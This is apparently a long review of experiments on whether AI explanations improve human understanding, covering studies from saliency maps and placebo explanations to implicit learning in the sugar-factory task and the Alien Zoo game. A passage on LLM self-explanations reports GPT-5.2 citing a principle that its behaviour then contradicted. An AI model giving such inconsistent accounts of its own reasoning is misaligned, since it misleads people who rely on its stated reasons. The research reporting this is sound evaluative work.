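In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% when they saw only its answers, and 74% when they also saw explanations. Measured against the answer-only group, the gain from adding explanations was 6 percentage points, whereas a comparison with only the group that had no AI would have shown a gain of 28.

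In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an AI's answers with explanations scored 28 points higher than people who had no AI. People who saw only the answers scored 22 points higher, so most of the gain didn't depend on explanations. The other 6 points are weak evidence of understanding, since anyone who copied every answer would have scored 75%. The groups without explanations had only 18 and 19 people, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

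However, their participants did not just copy the AI. When the AI was wrong, people who saw similar meals were right 63% of the time and people who saw lists of ingredients were right 48% of the time, while someone who always copied the AI would never have been right. But participants also got about a fifth of the questions wrong when the AI was right. Average performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so the averages did not reveal the difference in how well people caught errors. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who knows what churros look like could spot the mistake from the four similar meals. Chen and colleagues say explanations depend on this kind of prior knowledge.

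Buçinca and colleagues had another 183 people do a simulation task with the same meals, in which they knew the true fat content and had to predict the AI's decision. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, so the simulation task did not show the difference that appeared when people made real decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people can't do a simulation task without engaging with the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it.

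Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to make the decisions while thinking aloud. Their preferences between the explanations were closer to those of the simulation group than to those of people who had made the same decisions silently. The researchers suspect that talking made them think harder. Eleven people is a very small sample, but if the researchers are right, asking people for their reasons during a task can change how they do it. A researcher who wants to know whether people can explain their performance should probably ask afterwards.

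Placebo groups can be as revealing as answer-only groups. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed 796 people explanations of pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. They had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, then tested both on New York listings, where the New York model did better. The explanations were bar charts of how much each feature of a listing mattered, but the placebo group saw bars of random length.

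The placebo group, which saw random bars, should have answered 50% of the trials correctly but got 54.8%. They scored 49.5% on the first version of the data and 60.2% on the second, which had eight extra features. Dinu and colleagues think that participants may have picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions told them not to rely on it. Doing so gives the right answer in five of the ten trials in the first version and six of the ten in the second, which closely matches the scores. The researchers add that confirming this would take a separate experiment.

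The real explanations look less impressive when compared with the placebo than with guessing. With SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's output among the input's features, people answered 69.5% of questions correctly on the version with extra features, almost 20 points better than guessing but only about 9 better than with random bars. On the other version, people did 3 points better with SHAP than with random bars. The weights of a ridge regression, a simple model that many researchers consider interpretable by nature, are also a genuine explanation, but people shown them answered only 46.7% correctly on the version with extra features, considerably worse than with random bars.

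A more recent placebo experiment had a clearer positive result. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose the ages at which imaginary retirees should claim Social Security, the American state pension. During ten practice scenarios, a third of them received no explanations, a third received placebo explanations, and a third received explanations with useful information, written by the researchers. Nobody received explanations in the ten test scenarios that followed. People who had practised with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group, though not significantly smaller than the group with no explanations ($p = 0.07$). They also earned significantly more bonus money for accuracy than either of the other groups. The placebo group did no better than the group with no explanations, even though participants found both kinds of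 explanation equally satisfying.

This makes it unlikely that the useful explanations worked only by making people try harder, and people couldn't read the answers off the explanations once they were withdrawn. But it's not clear that people learned about a model. The researchers took the correct ages from an online calculator, so its output was correct by definition, and $f$ and $g$ were the same function. A good lesson on pension rules would have improved the scores in the same way.

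### Learning to predict a model

In simulation experiments, people try to predict the model's output, including its mistakes, so these experiments come closer to testing whether people understand the model. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports one with 1,150 people. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's outputs for seven new images without maps, and went through this cycle three times. Each person saw only one kind of map, so practice couldn't favour one kind over another. A control group saw maps computed from the image alone, in case any map at all made people pay more attention.

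One of the models distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half of the images in the experiment, so a dog expert who simply identified each animal correctly would have predicted only half of its outputs. In the last test, people who had trained without maps predicted 62.9% of the outputs, those who had trained with control maps 61.4%, and those who had trained with Grad-CAM maps 84.1%. Neither copying nor extra effort explains a gap of that size. The Grad-CAM group had evidently learned something that applied to new images, most likely that the model was responding to the snow.

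The maps helped less with a model that distinguished two families of leaves. People without maps improved by 8.5 points through practice alone, from 70.1% in the first test to 78.6% in the last. People with three kinds of map did significantly better than people without maps over the whole experiment, but in the last test they led by about 4 to 8 points. With a model that often confused red foxes with kit foxes, none of the six kinds of map helped.

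Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows people where to look but not what to look for. That is enough when the model relies on snow, but when the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people can't tell whether the model is responding to their shape, their width or something else. They support this with the finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike. If they are right, even a successful saliency map often works by directing attention, and people must work out for themselves what the model is responding to.

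A model can also be simple and still be hard to predict. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had 173 people work with models that sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, including a linear model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Participants guessed the linear model's output for a review, then edited the review to make the model less confident, watching its confidence change as they typed. Some participants saw highlights showing the words' weights during the training rounds, but nobody saw them during the test rounds. In the test, people who had trained with the highlights guessed 54.5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who had never seen them, so both groups did only slightly better than tossing a coin. Explanations of BERT, a neural network that processes language, didn't reliably improve people's guesses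 either.

In the editing task, most of the benefit came from seeing which words to change while they were highlighted. People who could see the highlights reversed the linear model's output for 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for people without highlights. After the highlights were removed, people who had trained with them reversed the output for 16.0% of reviews, compared with 15.0% for the others. Those who had trained with highlights still lowered the model's confidence by about 3 points more, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from −0.2 to 6.0.

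One group did keep its advantage after training with highlights and a list of the 20 words most typical of each label, which the researchers had obtained by training a linear model to imitate BERT. In the test rounds, this group reversed BERT's output for 31.6% of reviews, against 12.4% for people who had trained without explanations. Yet they guessed its output no better, with 55.7% correct against 57.1%. Arora and colleagues argue that to lower a model's confidence, a person needs to know only a few of the words it responds to, but to predict its output, they have to judge how all the words combine. Both tasks are supposed to measure $g^H$, yet the same explanation produced a large gain on one and none on the other. So "performance" covers more than one quantity, even when everyone agrees that the model is what people need to understand.

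In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use explanations to get their scores. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting the outputs of a model, such as one that graded wine. Some explanations showed a coloured bar for each feature, pointing towards one label or the other. Every student who saw these bars settled on roughly adding them up, and one noticed that "there is more blue". This works because the bars approximately add up to the model's output, so the students could get the answer from the explanation with a little arithmetic, without needing to know which feature each bar stood for.

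Bin Rawshan and colleagues then had 335 people predict outputs both with and without explanations, and inferred their strategies from the pattern of their answers. When the bars were present, the only reasoning strategy the researchers found was adding them up. When the bars were absent, between 32% and 65% of people, depending on the dataset, seemed to estimate the bars from memory and add those. The rest relied on a few features, as people who had never seen explanations did. People who had trained with explanations generally did better without them than people who had never had any. So the explanations taught them something lasting, but a test with the bars still on the screen would have greatly overstated how much.

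### Explanations written by language models

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can explain their own answers. Researchers often test these explanations by checking whether they help an observer predict the model's answer to a related question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A model answers that dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. An observer should then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the observer, even though the answer is correct.

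Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions described a person and asked for a judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and the two questions in a pair differed in only one or two details. If an observer's accuracy is $a_0$ without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the normalised gain is

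$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Going from 80% to 85%, for example, gives a normalised gain of 0.25. The models' explanations achieved between 0.11 and 0.37, or 4 to 11 percentage points.

Mayne and colleagues included a comparison that most earlier studies lacked. They gave observers explanations from a different model that had given the same answer to the original question. If explanations helped only by teaching observers about heart disease, these should have worked just as well. But observers did better with a model's explanation of its own answer, even when the other model was more capable, which is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the particular model. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a self-driving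 car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

The observers in this experiment were language models, so it shows that the information is there but not that people can use it. The gain may also depend on the kind of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used odd behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests, and found that the explanations of two models did not help any of five observer models. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), language models acting as judges were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 45.8% with a placebo and 47.9% with a real explanation, and the differences were not significant.

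Language models may also be poor substitutes for people in these tests. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had labelled exactly half of the texts correctly, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. But on several datasets, language models scored over 70% when given only the category names, without explanations or examples, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations then improved their scores little, apparently because the models were mostly doing the classification themselves.

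To prevent this, researchers can replace the category names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. They wrote one that gave the real name of each category, for instance that Class 0 meant "surgeon", and nothing about how the classifier worked. It beat every genuine method they tested. This is a variation on the copying example, and it happened in a test that researchers had designed to force observers to use the explanations.

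Experiments with people have found both large and tiny gains. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched a computer-controlled agent, predicted its next action, read an explanation written by a language model, and predicted again. Their odds of being right were between 4 and 18 times as high as in three comparison conditions, one without explanations and two with simpler ones. They did about as well as with explanations written by human experts. But participants knew nothing about the agent's behaviour beforehand and still had the explanation when they answered. If the explanation was that the agent always heads for the nearest exit, for example, they could predict the next move almost directly from it.

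Hong and Roth (2026) found much weaker results in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, which asked 28 people to predict answers by GPT-4, by then an old model. Participants saw its answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Since participants always saw the explanation on their second try, even this small gain might be due to trying again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations raised the accuracy of language models acting as judges by between 15 and 32 percentage points on average, far more than they did for people, so the models' gains would have been a poor guide to people's.

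Hong and Roth also had participants write down the reason for each prediction. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. For example, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and one participant reasoned that few students are therefore guaranteed lunch. But people could also give a sensible reason for a wrong prediction. One explanation had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that was persuasive but had no bearing on what the model would answer.

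## Skilled performance without the ability to say how

Some of Hong and Roth's participants gave sensible reasons for wrong predictions. Tjoa and Guan worried about the opposite case, in which people do well but can't say why. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s as implicit learning, and still disagree about what they have found. In these experiments, people usually learn from practice instead of from explanations. But the systems they learn are simple, sometimes a single equation, so the researchers know exactly what there is to understand, which nobody knows for a large neural network.

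### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, tested whether people who learn to control a system can also answer questions about it. In one task, participants had to bring a simulated sugar factory's output to 9,000 tons and keep it there. They typed in how many workers to employ, saw how much sugar the factory produced, and chose again.

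The factory follows a short equation. If $W_t$ is the workforce at step $t$, in hundreds, and $P_t$ is the output, in thousands of tons, then

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1}.$$

Both quantities run from 1 to 12, and the computer replaces any output beyond those limits with the nearest limit. It also randomly moves the output up or down by one unit on about two-thirds of the steps, so the researchers counted an output of 8, 9 or 10 as a hit. The minus sign makes the factory hard to control because the same workforce produces less sugar after a high output than after a low one, so no single number of workers reliably gives 9,000 tons. In another version, participants chatted with a computer character and tried to keep it "very friendly". The same equation determined the character's friendliness.

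With practice, people hit the target more often, but they got no better at answering written questions about the system. A typical question gave a workforce of 6, an output of 6 and a new workforce of 9, and asked for the next output, which the equation gives as 2 × 9 − 6 = 12. Participants also had to write down how they had tried to reach the target. According to a review by Dienes and Berry (1997), *Implicit learning*, many protested that they were "unable to put it into words". Others wrote only that they had increased and decreased the workforce to change the sugar level.

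Instruction had the reverse effect. Berry and Broadbent gave some participants a detailed verbal account of how the system worked. They answered the questions better than people without the instruction, but controlled the system no better. Thinking aloud during the task improved neither control nor answers on its own, but combined with the instruction it did improve control.

Perhaps the instructed participants had knowledge they could recite but didn't apply until talking made them consider it at each step. They would then resemble the biology student who has memorised a definition but can't use it. The results are consistent with this interpretation but don't prove it. They do show that people's performance and stated knowledge can each improve without the other.

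### Hitting the target without the rule

To land exactly on 9, a person needs a workforce halfway between the current output and 9. Somebody who knows this can respond to any output, but a person can also succeed by remembering what worked. The factory starts with an output of 6. A workforce of 7 then gives 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, and a workforce of 8 gives 10. Both count as hits, unless a random deviation takes the output to 7 or 11. The next time the output is 6, the person can choose 7 again without knowing why it works.

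A short list of such responses goes a long way:

| Current output | Workforce to choose | Next output, before any random deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 or 8 | 8 or 10 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 or 9 | 8 or 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 8 or 10 |
| 11 | 10 | 9 |

Someone who starts at 6 and follows this list will only see outputs between 7 and 11, so they never need another entry. They will do as well as someone who knows the rule, averaging about 25 hits in 30 trials.

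There is good evidence that people learn the task partly in this way. Dienes and Berry describe a 1989 experiment in which Marescaux, Luc and Karnas trained people on the factory task and then asked what they would do in particular situations, for example after employing 400 workers and producing 8,000 tons. People did better when the situations came from their own training session and the target was the same as before. In situations they had previously got right, they repeated their earlier response 57% of the time.

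In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey trained 20 people for 80 trials and then showed them all 12 possible outputs. Participants chose a suitable workforce for 26% of the outputs they had met in training, against 7% of those they hadn't. In a separate test, they said whether they remembered seeing each output. Recognising an output made no detectable difference to whether they responded to it correctly, though an experiment with 20 people could easily miss a weak connection. If there was no connection, many of these people couldn't have justified a choice even by saying that it had worked last time.

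A person can also score hits with a habit that ignores the factory's behaviour. Suppose they always employ 900 workers because 900 seems to go with 9,000. Without random deviations, an output that started at 6,000 would alternate between 12,000 and 6,000 and miss every time. The deviations gradually disturb this pattern and sometimes bring the output close to 9,000, where it may stay for a while.

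Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, simulated 5,000 players with this habit. The simulated players averaged 10.34 hits in 30 trials, whereas the human participants averaged 7.6 in their first 30 trials and about 9 in their next 30. Five of the 38 participants did say that keeping the workforce at about 900 was important. So the skill that people struggled to describe was often modest, far short of the 25 or so hits that the rule makes possible, and some of them may have had little to describe.

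### Why better controllers might know less

Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system better tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Across ten sets of results, the correlation between hits and correct answers averaged −0.31 and ranged from −0.80 to 0.21. Some psychologists took this as a sign that conscious and unconscious learning are separate processes that interfere with each other.

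Buchner and colleagues, who included Berry herself, proposed a simpler explanation. The system has 12 possible outputs and 12 possible workforces, and they call each of the 144 combinations, together with its result, a transition. Good controllers soon reach the target and stay near it, so they see the same few transitions repeatedly, while bad controllers see more of them. The questions cover the whole system, including transitions that good controllers rarely see. For example, somebody who always chose a workforce of 7 after an output of 6 has never seen what happens with a workforce of 9, but somebody who chose 9 by mistake has.

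In their first experiment, 38 students in Bonn controlled the factory for two blocks of 30 trials and then answered 12 questions. In the second block, students who saw more distinct transitions hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). Students were right more often about transitions they had seen (56%) than about others (39%). But the correlation between hits and correct answers was only −0.10, which was not significant.

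Buchner and colleagues suspected that some students didn't fit the pattern because they had learned almost nothing, or had learned enough to do both tasks well. They used a statistical analysis to separate 10 such students from the other 28. Among the 28, hits and correct answers correlated at −0.73. This means little by itself, because the analysis used those two scores to form the groups. But the analysis didn't use the number of transitions, which among the 28 correlated at −0.67 with hits and 0.64 with correct answers, as the explanation predicts.

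In a second experiment, with 81 students, one group kept the same target for three blocks of 20 trials, while the other received a new target in each block. The group with varied targets saw more transitions, 39.5 on average against 31.1, so Buchner and colleagues expected it to answer more questions, but it answered fewer, 8.2 out of 24 against 9.7. They suggest that these students saw too many transitions to remember them. The group also did worse on transitions it had seen than on those it hadn't. Its members had apparently noticed that the largest workforce always gives the largest output and the smallest workforce the smallest, whatever came before, which let them answer some questions about transitions they had never seen.

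So seeing more of a system helps people answer questions about it only while they can remember what they saw. Even in this task, people learned a little more than a list of cases. The explanation also accounts only for the negative correlation, not for why instruction failed to improve control. Still, something similar could happen when people work with an AI model. Somebody who quickly learns to get good results from it will see few of its failures and may do badly on questions about them despite having learned a good deal.

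### Passing the knowledge on

Written instructions, like questionnaires, can show what people are able to state. Stanley and colleagues (1989) had people stop after every ten trials of the sugar factory or the friendliness task and write complete instructions for somebody else. Other participants then tried to control the system using those instructions. Dienes and Berry report that the writers' scores sometimes rose suddenly, but their instructions didn't become more useful at the same time. The instructions helped other people only if the writers wrote them about four blocks, or 40 trials, after their own improvement.

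The timing of the question therefore matters. A researcher who asked straight after the improvement would have found that people couldn't explain it, but forty trials later the same people could have told somebody else what to do. It's not clear whether they had put their earlier knowledge into words or had since learned something new that was easier to state.

In another experiment by Stanley and colleagues, which Buchner and colleagues discuss, people controlled the system significantly better after receiving a simple rule of thumb for choosing their inputs. Berry and Broadbent's account of how the system worked had not helped by itself. People given a description of the equation still have to work out which workforce to choose, a step that a rule of thumb removes. Someone who can't describe the system might therefore still be able to give useful advice, and a questionnaire about the system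 would not detect that ability.

Even good advice can leave out much of what a person knows. In a common experiment on implicit learning, people memorise strings of letters such as MTTV and VXM, are told that the strings follow a set of rules, and then judge whether new strings follow them too. Dienes and Berry describe one such experiment from 1991 in which people judged 63% of the strings correctly, where guessing would give 50%. These people then described the rules or strategies they had used as fully as they could, but the researchers got only 53% right when they applied those descriptions to the strings. In a larger experiment by Mathews and colleagues (1989), people who followed written instructions from learners did substantially better than chance, but never as well as the learners.

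Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, used the sugar factory task again to test whether people could pass on what they had learned from it. From verbal reports and objective tests of awareness, Marescaux concluded that this knowledge is accessible to consciousness, and found little evidence for the strong separation between skill and stated knowledge that earlier researchers had proposed. This is consistent with the delay that Stanley and colleagues found, since people may eventually be able to state what they can't state at first.

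People's answers may also change before they improve. Sanderson (1989), in *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance*, ran four experiments to find out when performance and stated knowledge are associated. Sanderson argued that people start with beliefs about how a system works and may revise them a great deal before their answers become more accurate. In a transport task, the details of people's answers changed considerably as their performance rose, but the answers became only slightly more accurate. A researcher who counted only correct answers would have missed most of the change.

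### Asking the right question

Shanks and St. John (1994) made the most influential criticism of this research in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*. They set two requirements for concluding that people have learned something unconsciously.

They call one of these the information criterion: the researcher must ask about the knowledge that improved people's performance. Experiments from the 1950s show how easily a researcher can ask about the wrong knowledge. People said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured approval after every plural noun. They began to produce more plural nouns but couldn't report the connection. In 1961, Dulany showed that they had formed a different theory, that the experimenter approved when they stayed with the same kind of thing. Somebody who had won approval with "emeralds" would go on to "rubies", which is also a plural noun.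 They knew what they were doing, but a researcher looking for the word "plural" would have classed them as unaware.

The sensitivity criterion requires a test that detects all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does. Open questions often miss some of this knowledge. People can often recognise something they failed to recall, and they may not mention half-formed ideas because they think the researcher wants a complete rule. Shanks and St. John therefore recommend making the test of conscious knowledge as similar as possible to the performance test, with the same cues and little more than the instructions changed.

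They illustrate both requirements with an experiment by Lewicki and colleagues (1987). A target moved between the four quarters of a screen, and people pressed a matching button as fast as they could. In each series of seven positions, the first, third, fourth and sixth together determined the seventh. Over thousands of trials people became faster at the seventh, though none could state a rule. But the sixth position alone was informative, because after a target in one quarter, for instance, the next was twice as likely to appear in some quarters as in others. People could have become faster by learning fragments like this, and the researchers would not have counted a fragment as a correct report. The participants also had to recall the patterns without the screen or the buttons in front of them.

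Better tests often reveal more knowledge. In an experiment with letter strings, Dulany and colleagues (1984) had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. According to Dienes and Berry, the marked parts accounted for how well people had judged the strings. The participants could point to what they were using, even if they would have struggled to state the rules.

The sugar factory questionnaire may fail both requirements. Its questions were about what the factory would do next, but the participants needed to know which workforce to choose. If they had learned a list of responses, they might have been able to report it. Shanks and St. John suggest having each participant instruct a partner and checking whether the partner then performs equally well. Stanley and colleagues had done something similar, and the delay they found suggests that better questions don't remove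 the gap entirely.

Shanks and St. John accept that in many experiments people performed well but were poor at saying what they had learned. They object only to the inference that the learning was unconscious. Much of Tjoa and Guan's worry remains, because it is about whether people can explain their success, and someone can be conscious of many separate facts without being able to turn them into an explanation. But the objection does mean that researchers who test explanations of AI models should be careful about what they ask. Colin and colleagues' participants, for example, probably learned to predict the husky and wolf classifier by looking for snow. In that case, they would seem ignorant if asked how the network combines features, but not if asked what they looked for.

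Asking earlier can increase the knowledge that researchers are trying to measure. Shanks and St. John cite an experiment in which people saw pairs of pictures and later had to say which had gone together. They were aware of 77% of the pairings if they had been required to report on them during the learning stage, and of 18% if they had not. The questions had directed their attention to the pairings.

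### The dispute about unconscious learning

Dienes and Berry accept that sensitive tests reveal much of what people know. But they argue that knowledge can be unconscious in another sense, when people don't know that they have it. Researchers can test for this by having people rate their confidence in each answer. If people do better than chance on answers they call guesses, or are no more accurate when they feel confident than when they don't, they have knowledge they aren't aware of.

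Both things have happened in experiments with letter strings. In one, some participants had to produce random numbers while judging the strings, which made them less accurate when they had some confidence in their answers, but not when they thought they were guessing. This suggests that the two kinds of answer may depend on different kinds of knowledge. But nobody had directly applied these tests to the sugar factory, and Dienes and Berry themselves wrote that "the convincing evidence is not yet in".

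Other evidence comes from people with amnesia. Dienes and Berry describe a 1992 experiment in which amnesic patients judged new letter strings almost as well as other people did (63% correct against 67%) but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied (62% against 72%). It seems people can learn from examples they don't remember well. But Shanks and St. John point out that forgetting how one learned something is different from being unaware of it. For example, most people know that Paris is in France but don't remember learning it.

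The experiment that came closest to separating two learning systems failed to replicate. Hayes and Broadbent (1988) changed the rule in two versions of the friendliness task after people had learned it. The change did more harm in the version whose rule people found hard to report, but when people also had a distracting task, it did more harm in the version whose rule they could report easily. We would expect this pattern if people learned the two versions in different ways. Shanks and St. John report that Green and Shanks (1993) repeated the experiment and found that the change had similar effects in both versions, with or without the distraction.

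Reber (2013) traces much of this long-running dispute to the need to define this kind of memory by an absence, such as the absence of awareness. To show that people are unaware of what they learned, a researcher would have to prove that no test could reveal any awareness, which *Implicit Learning 50 Years On* describes as "an essentially intractable problem". The same problem arises in showing that people who improved with an explanation of an AI model can't say why they improved. The researcher can report that they failed to answer particular questions at a particular time, but someone else may find a question they can answer.

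### Invented reasons

People who don't know why they did something often give a reason anyway. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In their best-known example, shoppers compared several identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers didn't mention position, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them.

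According to Nisbett and Wilson, people in this situation rely on a theory about what usually causes such a choice, rather than looking inward. The quality of the fabric, unlike a pair's place on the table, is a plausible reason for preferring one pair of stockings. People's reports will therefore be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. On this view, even accurate reports are right only because the theory happens to fit.

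Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports did not. In one, participants with a fear of snakes watched slides of snakes while hearing a steady heartbeat that they believed was their own. Afterwards they approached a live boa constrictor more closely than people who knew that the sounds were meaningless. Yet when asked, they did not report being less afraid of snakes. In another, people wrote essays against their own opinions and changed their minds as a result. They then said they had held the new opinion all along, although they had given a different one a week before.

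If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a good explanation of one's own success is weak evidence of understanding. The doctor who credits the saliency maps with an improvement that came from practice may be sincere, but somebody who had never used the maps could give the same reason. To find out whether her account reflects anything she learned from the maps, a researcher could compare it with the guesses of people who know only that she used them. Her account of the model itself is easier to check, because a researcher can change the input and see whether the output changes as her account predicts.

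Critics have objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that evidence from some related experiments supports the opposite conclusion. They think it more useful to study when people have access to their reasons than to argue about whether they ever do. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that those who cite the stocking study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy have misidentified what introspection should be about. A shopper who says she chose a pair because it felt smoother may be reporting her impression correctly. Her mistake would be about what caused the impression, which she may never have been able to observe.

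## Experiments that measured performance, stated knowledge and felt understanding together

The sugar factory experiments didn't involve explanations of AI models. A more direct test of Tjoa and Guan's doubt would give people such explanations, measure their performance, and question them about what they learned. Many researchers also record felt understanding, which is a person's own rating of how well they understand something or how satisfying they find an explanation. Few experiments include all three measures. Three that do are based on a computer game called the Alien Zoo, which is simple enough for a reader to check what the scores mean.

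### A game about feeding aliens

In *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), each player looks after a pack of 20 aliens called shubs. In each of 12 rounds, the player chooses up to six leaves from each of five plants. A model predicts how well this diet suits the shubs, and the pack grows or shrinks by up to ten, but never falls below two. After every second round, all players see a summary of their last two choices. Those in the explanation group also see a counterfactual explanation for each choice, which is a different combination of leaves that would have given a better result.

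Nobody knows anything about feeding shubs beforehand, so a player who does well can't be relying on earlier knowledge, as somebody judging photographs of meals might be. The researchers also know exactly what there is to learn, because they invented the rule. Let $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ be the number of leaves of plants 2, 4 and 5. In the harder of the first study's two experiments, the shubs do better as $x_2$ rises from 1 to 5, but only if

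$$x_4 \in \{1, 2\} \quad \text{and} \quad x_5 \geq 4.$$

In the easier experiment, plant 5 makes no difference and only the condition on plant 4 remains. Plants 1 and 3 never matter. A sixth leaf of plant 2 breaks the pattern, so players can't win by always choosing as much as possible.

After the last round, players tick the plants they think were relevant, and then separately the plants they think were not. The researchers score each answer by counting how many of the five plants the player classified correctly, so random ticking scores 2.5 on average. Players also rate statements about the feedback, such as that it helped them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

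Kuhl and colleagues expected counterfactuals to improve players' understanding of the system, and this understanding to improve their play. If so, stated knowledge should rise along with performance. But players could also improve without understanding the system, because a counterfactual is a better choice than the one they made, and they can remember it and enter it in the next round. In the easier experiment, someone who settled on five leaves of plant 2, one of plant 4 and three of everything else would have an ideal diet, but might still believe that all five plants mattered.

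### Better play, with and without better answers

In the harder experiment, with 39 people in the analysis, counterfactuals improved both play and stated knowledge. Only about one in eight combinations of leaves meets both conditions, and players without counterfactuals learned nothing useful. By the last round, none of them had a pack larger than two. Players with counterfactuals improved steadily and were significantly ahead from the ninth round. When asked which of the five plants were relevant, they classified 3.00 correctly on average, against 1.90 for the other group. When asked which were irrelevant, they classified 3.21 correctly, against 2.42.

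One would hope to see this if a performance gain reflects understanding. But the comparison favors the explanations, because the players without them had hardly ever seen a diet that worked. They may have done badly on the questions for the same reason Buchner and colleagues' participants did badly on questions about parts of the sugar factory they had never seen.

The analysis of the easier experiment included 43 people. Players with counterfactuals were significantly ahead from the fifth round, though some of the others improved too. When asked which plants were relevant, the two groups scored 3.18 and 3.00, which is not a significant difference (p = .554). On the irrelevant plants they scored 2.82 and 2.86. At face value, the explanations made people better at the game without making them better at identifying which plants mattered.

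Kuhl and colleagues warn against reading the result this way, because the score may not be sensitive enough. Every player who saw counterfactuals named plant 2, the most important plant, compared with 57% of the other players. Players had evidently learned something from the explanations that they could state, but the total score did not reflect it.

The counterfactual group averaged 3.18 points, and one of those came from plant 2. That leaves 2.18 points for the other four plants, where random ticking would give 2. The group without explanations got 0.57 points from plant 2 and 2.43 from the other four. So the players with counterfactuals knew about plant 2 but were close to guessing about the rest. The counterfactuals may have misled them, since Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge that these can vary in the plants that don't matter. The scoring also favours players who tick few plants as relevant.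 In the easier experiment, a player who ticked none would classify three plants correctly, which is exactly what the group without explanations averaged.

The survey therefore has trouble meeting Shanks and St. John's sensitivity requirement. It also doesn't meet their information requirement, because players report only which plants mattered, not how they mattered. A player who ticks plants 2 and 4 gets full marks without knowing that shubs need a lot of one and very little of the other. Perhaps many players could have described a good diet if asked.

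The players' ratings depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the harder experiment, players given counterfactuals averaged 3.70 when asked whether the feedback had helped, compared with 1.79 for players without them. But the players without counterfactuals agreed more strongly that they had *understood* their feedback (4.11 against 3.70). Although they had learned nothing about shubs, their feedback was only a list of their own past choices, which is easy to understand.

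### Closest and plausible counterfactuals

The second study, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), compared two ways of producing counterfactuals. A "closest" counterfactual changes the player's choice as little as possible. A "plausible" one must be a combination from the model's training data, which often means a larger change. The researchers expected plausible counterfactuals to teach players more. They changed the rule so that either condition was enough: one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. They analysed the results of 74 people.

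The players with closest counterfactuals did better, with significant leads in the last two rounds. But they didn't score higher when asked which plants were relevant:

| Experiment | Group | How well they played | Plants classified correctly, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, harder | No explanations | Worse | 1.90 |
| First study, harder | Counterfactuals | Better | 3.00 |
| First study, easier | No explanations | Worse | 3.00 |
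| First study, easier | Counterfactuals | Better | 3.18 |
| Second study | Plausible counterfactuals | Worse | 3.21 |
| Second study | Closest counterfactuals | Better | 2.85 |

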